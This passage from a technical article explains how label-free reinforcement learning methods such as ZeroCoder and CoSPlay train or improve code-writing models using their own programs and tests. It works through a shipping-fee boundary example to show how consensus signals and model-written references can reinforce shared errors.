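2. A selection rule picks a group of programs that probably work. One rule, MaxPass, takes the programs that pass the most tests. Another is CodeT's rule, and a third, called B4, estimates which programs and tests are likely to be correct from the whole pattern of passes and failures.
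3. A program earns 1 point if it is in the group and nothing otherwise.
4. The procedure draws one program from the group at random, and a test earns 1 point if that program passes it.
5. A tool makes small changes to the chosen program, such as swapping a comparison. The test earns up to 1 further point for the share of these variants that fail it, and this maximum rises to 1.5 points during training.
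6. A test that can't run loses a point.

Step 5 guards against trivial tests. The table shows how it works in the shop example at the start of training. It assumes four variants of the chosen program, which change `>=` to `>` (or the reverse), 50 to 51, 0 to 1 and 5 to 6.

| Test | Chosen program is right | Chosen program has the boundary error |
|---|---|---|
| `shipping(50) == 0` | 1.75 | 0 |
| `shipping(50) == 5` | 0 | 1.5 |
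| `shipping(50) >= 0` | 1 | 1 |
| `shipping(80) == 0` | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| `shipping(80) == 5` | 0 | 0 |

The fault-revealing test earns the most if the group is right, but the self-confirming test earns the most if the group is wrong. In that case, one of the four variants is the correct program, and `shipping(50) == 5` earns credit for rejecting it. The safeguard makes tests stricter, but they still check for the chosen program's behavior, even when that behavior is wrong.

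(The table counts variants only if the chosen program passes the test. The published formula leaves this condition out, which would give an impossible test full credit for every variant. The software probably applies the condition, at least in scoring. The smallest model's tests failed a correct program 82.5% of the time before training, yet scored only 3% for catching variants.)

A second safeguard removes problems that offer nothing to learn. Before training, Fan and colleagues calculate the rank of each problem's table of passes and failures, which measures how many different patterns it contains. They drop problems with a rank below 2, where all the programs that pass any test pass the same ones. Of 5,000 problems, between 990 and 1,396 remain, depending on the model. If every program has the boundary error and otherwise behaves the same, the filter drops the problem. Training then can't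 reinforce the error, but it can't correct it either. If only five of the eight programs have the error, the problem can stay, and training may favor those five.

### ZeroCoder against supervised training

Fan and colleagues trained three Qwen models. The table gives each model's average score on code-writing benchmarks. The label-free column gives the range across four selection rules (B4 appears twice, with different settings).

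| Model | Before training | No labelled problems | Ten labelled problems | Full supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 18.0 | 18.8–20.2 | 21.1 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.4 | 33.5–34.6 | 35.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 34.7 | 35.1–39.8 | 42.2 | 43.2 |

Every label-free version improved on the original model. For the largest model, the best selection rule achieved 60% of the gain from full supervision, but the worst achieved only 5%. Fan and colleagues know which rule was best because they scored the results on benchmarks with ground truth, which a team without labelled problems could not have done.

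The differences between rules may also be partly chance. When the researchers added ten labelled problems to the best rule in the largest model, the score fell from 39.8 to 37.1. More supervision shouldn't lower the score, so gaps of two or three points in this table mean little.

The results that come close to full supervision depend on ten labeled problems, which have reference solutions and tests. The procedure uses these problems both to reward the model directly and to adjust the selection rule. Before each training step, it tries 80 settings of B4 and keeps the one that picks the most correct programs on them.

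This adjustment addresses ZeroCoder's main failure, which Fan and colleagues call selector drift. A fixed rule is based on assumptions about how reliable the programs and tests are, but training changes that reliability. On 300 training problems, the share of selected programs that were wrong fluctuated and sometimes rose during training. The tests also became less reliable in some versions. On LiveCodeBench, 84.4% of the largest model's tests were correct before label-free training. After training, 68.4% to 75.2% were correct with three of the four rules and 91.3% with CodeT's rule, though all four versions caught more seeded faults.

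Training a model on its own tests can easily harm it. When Fan and colleagues trained the largest model only as coder, its score fell from 34.7 to 31.1 with a fixed set of its own tests and to 32.9 with new tests at each step. In ZeroCoder with ten labelled problems, the model scored 42.2 with the reward for catching variants and 35.3 without it, which was close to its starting score.

ZeroCoder therefore shows that training doesn't always need ground truth. However, it is poor evidence that independence can replace ground truth, because its coder and tester are hardly independent. They share weights, and the tester's reward depends on agreeing with one of the coder's own programs. Agreement among many programs and tests replaces the outside standard, and it has the same weakness as in CodeT. Running the programs also provides a weak standard. In one of the paper's examples, the untrained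 model's program crashes, which shows that it is wrong without any test.

### Other label-free methods

*Self-Improving Code Generation via Semantic Entropy and Behavioral Consensus* (2026) also trains code-writing models without reference solutions or tests, by favouring programs that behave alike. Two of its models, CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder, became worse when trained on all problems, including those too hard for them. Removing the hard problems led to improvement. In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues describe a similar danger, which they call the consensus trap, in general reasoning tasks where majority answers serve as the training signal. The model's answers become more alike, and it grows confident in errors that it makes consistently.

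*CoSPlay* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of the same name that involves no training. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 test inputs. It works out the expected result for each input four times and keeps the test only if at least three answers agree. The system then repairs or replaces programs and tests over up to five rounds, based on which programs pass which tests.

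With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this raised the share of correct tests from 14.6% to 78.3% and the share of correct picks among 16 programs from 22.1% to 33.2%. CURE's model of the same size, trained on ground-truth tests, picked correctly 32.9% of the time. Easier inputs may account for some of the correct tests, but the tests did become more useful, since they also raised the share of correct picks among the original model's programs from 22.1% to 31.9%.

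CoSPlay is weakest against a shared misreading. If the model always reads "from 50 euros" as "above 50 euros", its four answers agree on 5 euros and CoSPlay keeps the false oracle. If the model does write the correct test, `shipping(50) == 0`, but all 16 programs have the boundary error, no program passes and CoSPlay replaces the test. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that such a test may expose a bug all the programs share, but they consider the test more likely to be wrong.

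They also expect the method to fail when a model is too weak for the problems, because passing more tests then no longer suggests that a program is correct. Strong models have less to gain. DeepSeek-V3.2's correct picks rose only from 65.7% to 68.2%.

### When a model writes the reference

A reference solution may come from a model. LiveCodeBench has no official solutions, so to score ZeroCoder's tests, Fan and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen3-235B, write eight programs per problem and chose one that passed all the official tests. That reference can still contain any error the official tests miss. If they had left out the 50-euro order, as in the CURE example, a reference with the boundary error could have passed, and a tester that misread the problem in the same way would have scored higher. Shared misreadings are a particular concern here because the trained models are also Qwen models.

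The reference's independence matters as much as the tester's. Mughal and Bilal rank a separately developed reference as the strongest kind, followed by comparison among existing programs and then agreement among programs from one model. Their ranking is a conceptual argument, and they did not measure error rates. Zhang and colleagues' results support ranking agreement among one model's programs low. They found that incorrect programs written by language models tended to fail the same tests, especially when the same model wrote them, while people's errors varied more.

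A model-written reference program can still catch some errors. A slow program that tries every possibility is often easier to get right than a fast one, so it can expose mistakes in the fast one's algorithm, but not a misreading of the task that its author shares with the coder.

The harm also depends on how accurate the reference is. In one experiment in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, a model wrote the answer key for a task of picking words that fit a mechanical rule, and the key contained 93% of the right answers. A model trained with this key was 1.9 percentage points less accurate than one trained with the complete key, and it did worse in all six pairs of runs.

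Calling a standard "ground truth" doesn't show where it came from. Hu and colleagues list AceCoder's 22,000 training examples as ground-truth data, although a model wrote AceCoder's tests. Before relying on a reference, a team should find out who or what wrote it and what has checked it since. The shop's owner could settle the most important result by confirming that an order of exactly 50 euros ships free.
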